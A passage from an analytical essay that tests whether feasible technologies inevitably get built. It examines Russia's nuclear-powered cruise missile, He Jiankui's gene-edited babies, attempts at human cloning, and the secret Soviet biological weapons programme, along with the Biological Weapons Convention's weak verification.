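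Missile defence may not be Russia's only reason for building the missile. Hecla and Kemp note that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, and they think the missile is partly a prestige weapon. Hecla also suspects that somebody in the nuclear industry may have talked Putin into it, or that Russia wants the reactor for drones and spacecraft. If so, missile defence was more an excuse than a cause. American restraint did not protect against any of these motives.

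Putin announced Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile 54 years after the US cancelled Pluto, but if Russian work really began in 2001, the abstention lasted only about 37 years. In 2017, someone who doubted that feasible technologies are inevitably built could have cited the nuclear-powered cruise missile as one with no known prototype, though Russian engineers may already have been testing one. The Mach 3 version remains unbuilt, but Russia's slower missile does much the same job and is a prototype by any reasonable description.

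### Was it cheap to give up?

Pluto was arguably a weak test, because the United States lost little by cancelling it. Its supporters would have disagreed, since Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated that a hundred of the missiles, at under $1 billion, would match the striking power of sixty missile submarines. But a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more striking power.

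Burevestnik does not seem to add much to Russia's arsenal either. Hecla and Kemp conclude that it is not "a strategic game-changer". It flies no faster than an airliner, its size may make it easier to spot on radar, and defenders who detect it can shoot it down like other cruise missiles. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies missiles at Middlebury College, told Michigan Public that the weapon looked "kind of useless".

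The reply is right that Pluto is weak evidence about whether a state would give up something it really needed. But the weapon's low value makes Russia's later pursuit of one more worrying. Russia persisted through repeated failures and a fatal accident to build a missile that hardly improves its position. If such a weak incentive was enough for one capable actor, a more valuable technology would presumably tempt somebody sooner.

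The Russian flight has not yet set off a visible arms race, and the United States has not announced a successor to Pluto. Hecla and Kemp find that most recent papers on uncrewed nuclear aircraft come from China, but those published since 2018 describe only calculations, with no public sign of experiments. Other governments may be holding back, or they may agree with Lewis that the missile is not worth copying.

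## Heritable gene editing and human cloning: one done, one apparently not

A handful of people with access to a fertility clinic can change the genes of a future child, whereas only a state could build a nuclear-powered missile. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, did so in 2018, although most scientific bodies that had taken a position opposed it. Reproductive cloning, making a child with the same genes as an existing person, requires similar skills and provoked even stronger objections. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done it, although the first sheep cloned from an adult was born thirty years ago.

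### What makes an edit heritable

Doctors already edit patients' genes in somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells. These cells play no part in reproduction, so patients' children cannot inherit any mistakes. In 2023 American regulators approved the first treatment made with CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, for sickle cell disease. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. The change can reach every cell of the resulting child, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

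Embryo editing is attractive partly because of its price. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions of dollars each, while one entrepreneur thought editing an embryo in a dish might cost as little as a few thousand.

Doing it safely is much harder. CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the cut, but it sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the cell sometimes makes the wrong repair. It also tends to edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, which makes the embryo a mosaic, with different DNA in different cells. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a good result from those few does not prove the rest are sound.

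### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, chose to edit CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. Some people, mostly of European descent, inherit a version of the gene called delta 32, which lacks 32 letters of DNA. People with two copies of it are highly resistant to the virus, and He wanted to give children the same protection.

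He used a Chinese HIV support group to find couples in which only the man had HIV. Clinics can wash the virus out of sperm, as He's team did, so the couples did not need gene editing to have healthy children. But Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the offer of free treatment was a strong inducement. He edited embryos for seven couples, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. A court later found that he had forged documents to get past the ethics review. It also found that he had deceived the doctors, who did not know that the embryos they placed in two women had been edited, as South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports.

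One of the women gave birth to twin girls in the autumn of 2018. On 25 November Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, reported finding He's plans in a Chinese clinical trial registry. Within hours He announced the births in videos on YouTube, calling the girls Lulu and Nana. Three days later he told a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong that there was a second pregnancy. The public learned of this third child's birth only when the court confirmed it at the end of 2019, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*.

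The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It gave one colleague two years and another an eighteen-month suspended sentence.

### What the edits achieved and missed

He Jiankui's team wrote in an unpublished manuscript that they had successfully edited the twins' CCR5 genes and expected complete or partial resistance to HIV. Outside experts who read it disagreed. The team had not reproduced delta 32 in either girl. Both of Nana's copies of the gene had changes that probably disable it, but nobody had seen those changes in a person before. One of Lulu's copies was missing fifteen letters and the other was unchanged, and people with one working copy can catch HIV. JURIST's *Chinese gene-editing scientists convicted of illegal medical practice* (2019) adds that the embryos may have had unintended changes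 elsewhere in their DNA. Geneticists also saw signs of mosaicism in the data.

Almost nothing about the children has become public since then. He told an interviewer for Michigan Public (2023) that they were living a "normal, peaceful, nondisturbed life" and declined to give details. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that nobody independent has evaluated their health. Without such an evaluation, three children are very weak evidence that embryo editing is safe, though some people treat their births as a demonstration of it.

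### Why the norm did not stop him

The professional norm against heritable editing was very broad. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review from April 2018, found that most published statements expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reports that in an earlier survey of fourteen countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, thirteen prohibited germline modification.

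But many of the statements said "not yet" rather than "never", which left each scientist to decide when the time had come. Even after He Jiankui's announcement, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called his kind of experiment too risky but said in the same statement that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report by the American academies, which tentatively accepted heritable editing under strict conditions, though he had not met them.

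The experiment was also easy. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote a book about the affair, said in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands, of scientists" could have done it, given "the money and stupidity". In Greely's view, He Jiankui had no expertise in human reproduction, genetics or genome editing. When so many people can break a norm, even very wide agreement may not be enough to prevent it.

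The norm also did not require anyone to report a violation. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of the first pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected by email but did not make it public, and several other American scientists knew something of He's intentions. The secret lasted at least seven months, until a journalist discovered it.

A 2003 rule from China's health ministry already forbade the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but it carried no criminal penalty of its own, so prosecutors used the law against unlicensed medical practice. A new civil code then required research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry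 issued ethical guidelines that again ruled out clinical germline editing.

The most thorough count of national rules comes from the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020), who surveyed 106 countries. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that 96 of them had relevant policy documents, ranging from statutes to codes of conduct. Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed it. Not all of these documents carry legal penalties.

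The norm has held better since He's experiment. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but the health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. A columnist whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in 2026 had heard from scientists who privately favoured embryo editing. Most would not say so publicly, and the columnist had no doubt that they were mindful of He's fate. As of late 2026, eight years after the twins were born, no other birth of an edited child has been confirmed outside He's experiment.

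### The new companies

The restraint now faces pressure from investors. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur and He Jiankui's former wife, announced a company called Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first to announce plans to make gene-edited babies. That autumn Lucas Harrington, who had trained in the laboratory of CRISPR's co-inventor Jennifer Doudna, launched Preventive with almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Harrington said he wanted to find out whether embryo editing could be safe. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions.

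In May 2025 three organisations representing people who work on gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) proposes enforcing it by having governments strengthen their bans, universities and funders deny rewards to researchers who violate it, and suppliers restrict access to equipment and materials. These measures are more practical than those of March 2019, when leading scientists asked countries to commit voluntarily to approving nothing until certain conditions were met. Still, the 2025 statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes.

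The organisations have a stake in this, since many of their members sell or develop somatic treatments. They warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole. This stake is a reason to discount their claim that there is no medical need for heritable editing, but also to expect them to keep opposing it. They repeated their position in November 2025, and Smith and Hunt (2026) restated the case the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

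In the United States, the main barrier is a clause that Congress has attached to the annual budget since 2015. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, from considering any application for a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Companies cannot legally run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the clause works as a ban, but Congress could end the ban by leaving the clause out of the budget. Companies could also go abroad. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, and Baylis and colleagues listed the Emirates among five countries with exceptions to their bans.

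Meanwhile the technique has improved. In 2020 Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used CRISPR on human embryos to remove a mutation that causes blindness. About half of the repairs failed, and some embryos lost an entire chromosome. In June 2026 the same laboratory reported much cleaner results with base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and swaps single letters instead of cutting through both strands. But according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, embryos stopped developing if the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein, and most of the edited embryos were still mosaics. Egli's team called clinical use premature, and The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticized press coverage for making the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports.

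The experiment broke no law, but Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that it may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academic laboratories. Nucleus Genomics, a company that already screens embryos for disease risks and traits such as height, is supporting the next stage.

By the end of 2026 none of these companies was known to have started a pregnancy. Manhattan Genomics closed in March after what Tie called a conflict between its founders. Her next company, Origin Genomics, said it would work only in the United States and was "solely focused on research". *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin was testing its methods for repairing genes in cells. Preventive was still pursuing embryo editing in May, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified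 babies* (Piquard, 2026).

It is unclear who would buy heritable gene editing. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so editing helps only if every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of nineteen genetic disorders that found this probably applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, though there may be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who are certain to pass on mutations for sickle cell disease.

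Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotech company, concluded in a 2025 talk that heritable modification is "only for enhancement", and said that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. But intelligence depends on very many genes, and Egli guesses that scientists could change perhaps three to five in one embryo. The medical market is tiny, and nobody can yet provide the enhancements that would have a larger one.

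### How far cloning has come

To clone a mammal, a scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg and puts in the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. A chemical or electrical signal starts the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The scientist transfers the embryo to a surrogate mother some days later. The offspring has the same nuclear DNA as the donor, like an identical twin born years later, although a few genes outside the nucleus come from the egg.

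Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland made Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. They put udder cells into 277 eggs, obtained 29 embryos fit to transfer, and got one lamb. Other laboratories later cloned mice, cattle, cats and dogs, and an American company now sells cloned dogs for around $50,000.

Primates turned out to be much harder to clone. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and his colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University cloned human embryos and grew them for about a week, to the stage at which fertility clinics often transfer embryos to the womb. Adding caffeine helped by keeping the eggs from starting to develop too early. The team made the embryos to get stem cells and never attempted a pregnancy. They had used skin cells from a fetus and a baby, but in 2014 two other groups, one led by Egli, got similar results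 with cells from adults.

In January 2018 scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two macaques called Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The team had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 surrogates. Another 181 embryos, made from adult cells and transferred to 42 surrogates, led to 22 pregnancies but only two live births, and both infants died within two days. A year later the institute announced five clones of a young monkey it had gene-edited, made using 325 embryos and 65 surrogates.

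Laboratories have made cloned human embryos, and a cloned embryo of a fairly close relative of humans can develop into a living animal. Nobody has publicly shown that a cloned human embryo can do the same.

### People who tried

Several people have said they wanted to clone a human being. The best documented is Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former state legislator in West Virginia, whose baby son had died after heart surgery. Around 2000 he put about $500,000 into a laboratory for Clonaid, a company founded by the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on earth. The FDA, which had claimed authority over human cloning in 1998, investigated the laboratory, and Hunt gave up the project in 2001.

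In December 2002 Brigitte Boisselier, the head of Clonaid, announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born. She promised genetic tests, and Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, had agreed to arrange independent ones, but he never got access to the family and said the affair might be a hoax. Clonaid claimed further births and has never produced evidence of any. Given how badly cloning worked in monkeys at the time, even for experts, the claim was almost certainly false.

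Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, is harder to dismiss because he reported only failed attempts. In 2009 he told the Independent that he had cloned fourteen human embryos and transferred eleven of them to four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. Nobody has confirmed this either, but if it is true, at least one person has tried and failed to clone a child.

### A ban that nearly everyone wanted

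Hardly any country defended reproductive cloning when France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty to ban it in 2001. The negotiations failed because the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and China wanted to allow. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity.

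The same quarrel blocked a law in the United States. The House of Representatives twice voted to ban all human cloning, but the Senate could not agree on whether to exempt research. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries and several American states have also banned it. The United States has the most private fertility clinics willing to experiment but no federal statute against reproductive cloning, which suggests that something besides law has helped prevent it.

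### Norms, difficulty or lack of interest?

Low success rates explain fairly well why nobody appears to have cloned a person in the first two decades. Before 2013 a few laboratories had reported growing cloned human embryos to the stage at which clinics transfer them, but nobody could do it reliably. Nobody reported cloning a monkey from a body cell until 2018. Someone who ignored every objection in 2005 would probably have failed anyway, as Zavos said he did.

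Since then, difficulty has been a weaker explanation. In the Shanghai institute's 2019 work on macaques, each live birth took an average of 65 embryos and 13 surrogates. According to Undark, one woman usually produces ten to twenty eggs in a fertility cycle. Even if every egg gave a usable embryo, 65 embryos would take four to seven donors, and in practice probably several times as many. Cloning might work better or worse in women than in macaques, but on these figures a cloned child would cost perhaps a few million dollars, which many people could afford.

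Attempts to clone a human would involve unavoidable losses. At the success rates seen in monkeys, most surrogates would never carry a pregnancy to term, some would miscarry late, and some babies might die soon after birth. These low success rates are a large part of what people object to, so they are hard to separate from the moral objections. If cloning worked as well as ordinary fertility treatment, only the objections about identity and dignity would remain, and it is unclear how many doctors they would deter.

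Demand for human cloning exists but is small. Hunt's spending shows that a bereaved parent may pay a great deal for it, and Clonaid said it had many customers. But infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a clone would not bring a dead child back. No state, drug company or large investor is known to have wanted a cloned human. Embryo editing has attracted far more money than human cloning.

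The contrast with He suggests another explanation, which is that no one has yet been both able and willing to clone a person. Scientists in Oregon and Shanghai had the skill but did not want to clone people. Their reputations and funding depended on not doing so, and the Shanghai group said publicly that it had no intention of cloning humans. Clonaid and Zavos were willing but apparently lacked the skill. CRISPR was so easy to use that an outsider like He could be both willing and able to edit embryos. Cloning a primate requires steady hands, years of practice and a large supply of eggs, so far fewer people can do it, and most of them would risk their careers by cloning a person.

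### Could there be a secret clone?

A cloned child would look like an ordinary child who strongly resembles one parent. Proving that the child was a clone would take a DNA test showing that the child and the donor match as closely as identical twins. Nobody would run that test unless they suspected cloning or did it by accident, for example if a parent and child both sent saliva to a genealogy company.

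He Jiankui's case suggests how such a secret might come out. He wanted recognition, so he registered his trial, hired a publicist and prepared to publish. Someone who cloned a child for fame would presumably also come forward, with better evidence than Clonaid's. A rich client who only wanted a child would have good reason to stay quiet, and the doctor would too, now that the Chinese amendment and similar laws are in place.

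The number of people involved makes secrecy harder. He Jiankui's team needed seven couples and forged documents, and several outsiders still knew. A cloning project would probably need more women, many of whom would go through failed pregnancies, and any of them might talk. It is possible that someone has cloned a human in secret, but each year without a leak makes that somewhat less likely, at least for the years when success rates were as low as those in monkeys.

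### Applying the four tests

Heritable editing was feasible, and He Jiankui badly wanted to do it. But it fails the third test, because three children were born from embryos he edited. A prototype only has to work, however badly, so this one counts even though his edits did not reproduce delta 32 and nobody has shown that any of the children resists HIV. The case therefore supports the claim that everything feasible gets built once. CRISPR became available in 2012, so the abstention lasted about six years.

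Reproductive cloning does better on the same tests. It has probably been feasible since about 2018, though only a birth could prove it. Hunt, Clonaid and Zavos had reasons to do it, and Hunt spent a substantial amount of money on it. There is no known instance. The hardest question is whether a decision explains the absence. The teams most able to clone a human chose not to, for moral and professional reasons, while those who tried seem to have failed. If the budget and knowledge had been the same but there had been no norms or laws against it, somebody would quite likely have tried with competent help in the past eight years, and might well have succeeded.

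Human cloning is thus a better candidate for a deliberately unbuilt technology than the Boeing 2707 or Project Pluto, where cost or redundancy explains the cancellation at least as well. But the restraint has been seriously tested for only about eight of the thirty years since Dolly, and never by a customer with a state's resources.

Further progress could weaken that restraint or make it unnecessary. In 2025 Mitalipov's laboratory reported putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs, as in cloning, and then inducing the eggs to discard about half of the chromosomes so that sperm could fertilise them. Most of the resulting embryos stopped growing early, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. If the method ever works, people who cannot produce eggs could have children genetically related to both parents, which would remove one of the more sympathetic reasons for cloning. But more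 clinics would also learn most of the steps needed to make a clone.

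## Biological weapons: renounced by treaty, built in secret

From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working secretly on biological weapons, after it had signed a treaty against them. Keeping a human clone secret would require the silence of perhaps a few dozen. Biological weapons use germs, or poisons made by living things, to harm people, animals or crops. Several countries had made them by 1945, so biological weapons in general don't count as an unbuilt technology. But the United States destroyed a working arsenal, and governments may have stopped short of building particular weapons that people had discussed.

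### Why the United States gave them up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated". The country had been developing the weapons since the Second World War, and large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested they would work over wide areas. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

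Nixon's public reason for renouncing biological weapons was that they have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", possibly including worldwide epidemics. In private he seems to have thought them unnecessary. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

The advice he received was also mostly about American interests. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May 1969. The president's science advisers favoured ending the programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger well, wrote several papers for him, according to the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970*. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear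 weapons gained little from biological ones, and that perfecting them would show poorer countries how to kill on the same scale cheaply.

Nixon also had political reasons to renounce biological weapons. Protesters objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah near an Army test of nerve gas. The renunciation let him answer some of this criticism while the Army kept using tear gas and herbicides.

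### A treaty without inspectors

In the same statement, Nixon (1969) backed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It had 186 parties by the end of 2024 (US State Department, 2025).

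The convention forbids countries from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban therefore depends on intent. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may have the same equipment and grow the same germs, so even an inspector with full access would have to infer the purpose from the amounts, the records and whatever else was on the site.

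A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. Since 1987 the parties have also promised to exchange information every year, but only a little over 110 did so in 2024, and nobody is assigned to verify the declarations. The United States could tolerate such a weak treaty because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and was relying on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

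### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion to use genetic engineering, then brand new, to make germs better suited to war. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the result as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

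Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants existed mainly to start production if a major war seemed near, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year. A widely quoted estimate puts the staff at about 60,000.

The Soviet Union hid most of the work inside civilian science. In *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker counted nearly fifty institutes and plants that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The defence ministry ran five more. Even managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological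 Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

Soviet biologists had their own reasons for wanting the programme. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind the West's. Zilinskas argues that biologists decided to "play the military card", promising weapons to get money and permission for genetic engineering. If he is right, the programme expanded as much because of biologists' ambitions for their field as because of any military need.

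From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and even after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret programme continued. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggesting that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The treaty had no inspections through which the Soviet Union could have found out that the story was false.

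### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the visits

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter in 1980, but could not prove it. Meselson examined the Soviet explanation during the 1980s and found it plausible.

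Meselson changed his mind once he could visit the city. In 1992 and 1993 he and his colleagues interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on 2 April. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples and notes that the KGB had missed. Access to the city let a small team of scientists settle a question that intelligence agencies had been unable to resolve for thirteen years.

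The wider programme came to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to stop. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied it to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and came away convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts insisted it was not.

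Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, joined a return visit to the United States that December. He had believed the Americans were cheating too, but found abandoned buildings and civilian research. He defected in 1992. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and promised to end it, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories. Talks about the details had collapsed by 1996. Foreign aid opened up the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which had turned to legitimate work, but the three main military laboratories remained closed.

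### Who is accused now

The State Department's 2025 report alleges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes in violation of the convention. It describes the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled". It also claims that Iran still intends to do offensive research, and that China, which joined the convention in 1984, had a weapons programme until at least the late 1980s. American officials do not know whether China ever got rid of the programme.

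These are a rival's accusations, and the published version includes little of the evidence. The case against Russia rests largely on its secrecy, its failure to account for the old programme, and expensive renovations at a military institute near Moscow. All of that fits a weapons programme, but a secretive country might also renovate a laboratory for defence. In 2014 Leitenberg thought outsiders had no way of knowing whether offensive work continued in the closed laboratories. A Russian spokeswoman dismissed the State Department's 2021 report as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

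Secrecy has also raised doubts about the United States. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. The government called the work defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the convention.

### Weapons that nobody seems to have made

The best-known example is a weapon aimed at a particular population. The US Army's journal Military Review published an article about "ethnic weapons" in 1970, and people have worried about them ever since. South Africa's apartheid government seems to have come closest to wanting one. In 1998 scientists from its secret weapons programme told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had worked on a way to make Black women infertile without their knowledge. They are not known to have succeeded. In 2012 Russia's defence minister listed "genetic" weapons among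 those Russia planned to develop, and the government later deleted the remark from the public transcript, according to Zilinskas and Mauger (2018). It is not clear what he meant.

Ethnic weapons probably fail the first test for a counterexample because, as far as is known, nobody has been able to build one. People differ genetically much more within populations than between them, so such a weapon would probably miss many of its intended victims and harm many other people. Nobody can yet make mirror bacteria either, which would be made of mirror-image molecules.

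A biological warhead for an intercontinental missile is a better candidate for a weapon left unbuilt on purpose. Alibek said that the Soviet Union had prepared some, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them. He also found that after almost twenty years of trying to improve its strains, the Soviet Union still had only genetically unmodified ones in its stockpile in 1990. That looks more like slow progress than restraint. There is no sign that anyone decided, on principle, to do without engineered germs or missile warheads.

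Carus (2014), reviewing the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, warns against reading much into such gaps. The historians could describe only two Soviet biological weapons, a bomblet and an aircraft sprayer, and Carus finds it hard to believe that such a large programme produced so little. They also found code names for projects they could learn nothing more about, and they found nothing about the intelligence services' laboratories. Most of what historians know comes from people in the civilian half of the programme. The officers who would know which weapons existed have never talked, except to deny that the programme was offensive.

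### How much does silence prove?

The Soviet case makes it hard to conclude much from the absence of a known weapon. The program involved some fifty sites and tens of thousands of people, yet it went about seventeen years without being conclusively exposed, and its exposure then depended on one man defecting. Von Neumann had thought military science could stay secret for only about five years.

The lack of any exposure is still some evidence that a country has no secret programme. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 10% chance of running one, and that such a programme has a 50% chance of being exposed within twenty years. If twenty years pass without exposure, the chance that the country has a programme falls to about 5%. With only a 10% chance of exposure, it would fall to about 9%.

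A lack of evidence for a weapons programme means more after inspectors have searched for one, but they can take years to uncover it. United Nations inspectors entered Iraq in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, with far greater powers than any ordinary treaty would allow, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. Suspicion can be just as misleading as a lack of evidence. In 2003 the American government was confident that Iraq had a new biological programme, but its own investigators found none after the invasion.

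### Why the usual reasons did not stop the Soviet Union

People usually attribute restraint over biological weapons to moral disgust, the weapons' poor military value, the danger to one's own side, or the possession of nuclear weapons. All of these applied to the Soviet Union to some extent, but they didn't stop it from building biological weapons in secret.

Moral disgust at biological weapons made Soviet leaders hide their programme. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted in public that the country was "fully prepared" to use germs and poison gas if an enemy did so first. Zilinskas reports that other leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. The stigma may have done more to discourage use than development. Historians have not confirmed any large Soviet attack with germs, even in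 wartime.

Biological weapons are also awkward for soldiers to use. Carus points out that living organisms often gain or lose traits unexpectedly, while a weapon designer needs them to be predictable. The weapons take days to make anyone ill, and the weather can ruin an attack. These drawbacks helped persuade American officials to give up the weapons, but Soviet scientists and officials had careers and budgets that depended on the work. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile also suggests that a weapon can get funding without being very useful.

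Accidents did not deter the Soviet government either. In 1937 a scientist at its main germ-warfare institute caught plague in the laboratory, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. The authorities moved the institute to an island and continued its work. They also continued the weapons program after the Sverdlovsk accident. The United States had mostly avoided diseases that pass easily from person to person, but the Soviet Union prepared weapons with smallpox and plague.

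Nuclear weapons explain the American decision best, and perhaps the British one, since Britain had also given up its germ weapons after getting the bomb. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it expanded its biological weapons programme. Having a substitute made biological weapons easier to give up, but a government still had to want to do so.

The two countries may have acted differently partly because their leaders heard from different people. Nixon heard from civilian scientists and officials who had nothing to lose if the programme closed. In Moscow, according to Leitenberg, a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials in charge of military industry kept the programme going, and the military habitually lied even to the Politburo. With only two countries to compare, this is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a difference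 in moral feeling.

Most countries appear to have kept the promise. Many people had feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention much of the credit for preventing this. It is hard to say how much credit the convention deserves, because most parties presumably would not have built such weapons anyway.

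### Attempts to add verification

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The talks collapsed after the American government rejected the draft in July 2001. The government argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats, and that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

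The first objection is partly right, given how long Iraq held out against much tougher inspectors. But inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. Visits would have forced the Soviet Union to disguise dozens of sites well enough to fool specialists, and in January 1991 it failed to do so at any of the four sites they saw. The weak point was access to the military laboratories, which no later agreement has provided. Inspectors of AI agreements would face a similar difficulty wherever permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment.

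A working group set up in 2022 is now trying again. On the second day of its August 2026 meeting in Geneva, its chair reported that 90.6% of its final report's text had formal approval, but that approval lapses if the countries cannot agree on the whole. Every country has to consent, and Russia and Iran had objected at recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about legally binding verification, although President Trump had told the United Nations a year earlier that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. Delegates spent much of the second day on two proposed bodies, one to advise on science and the other to organise international assistance, rather than on inspections.

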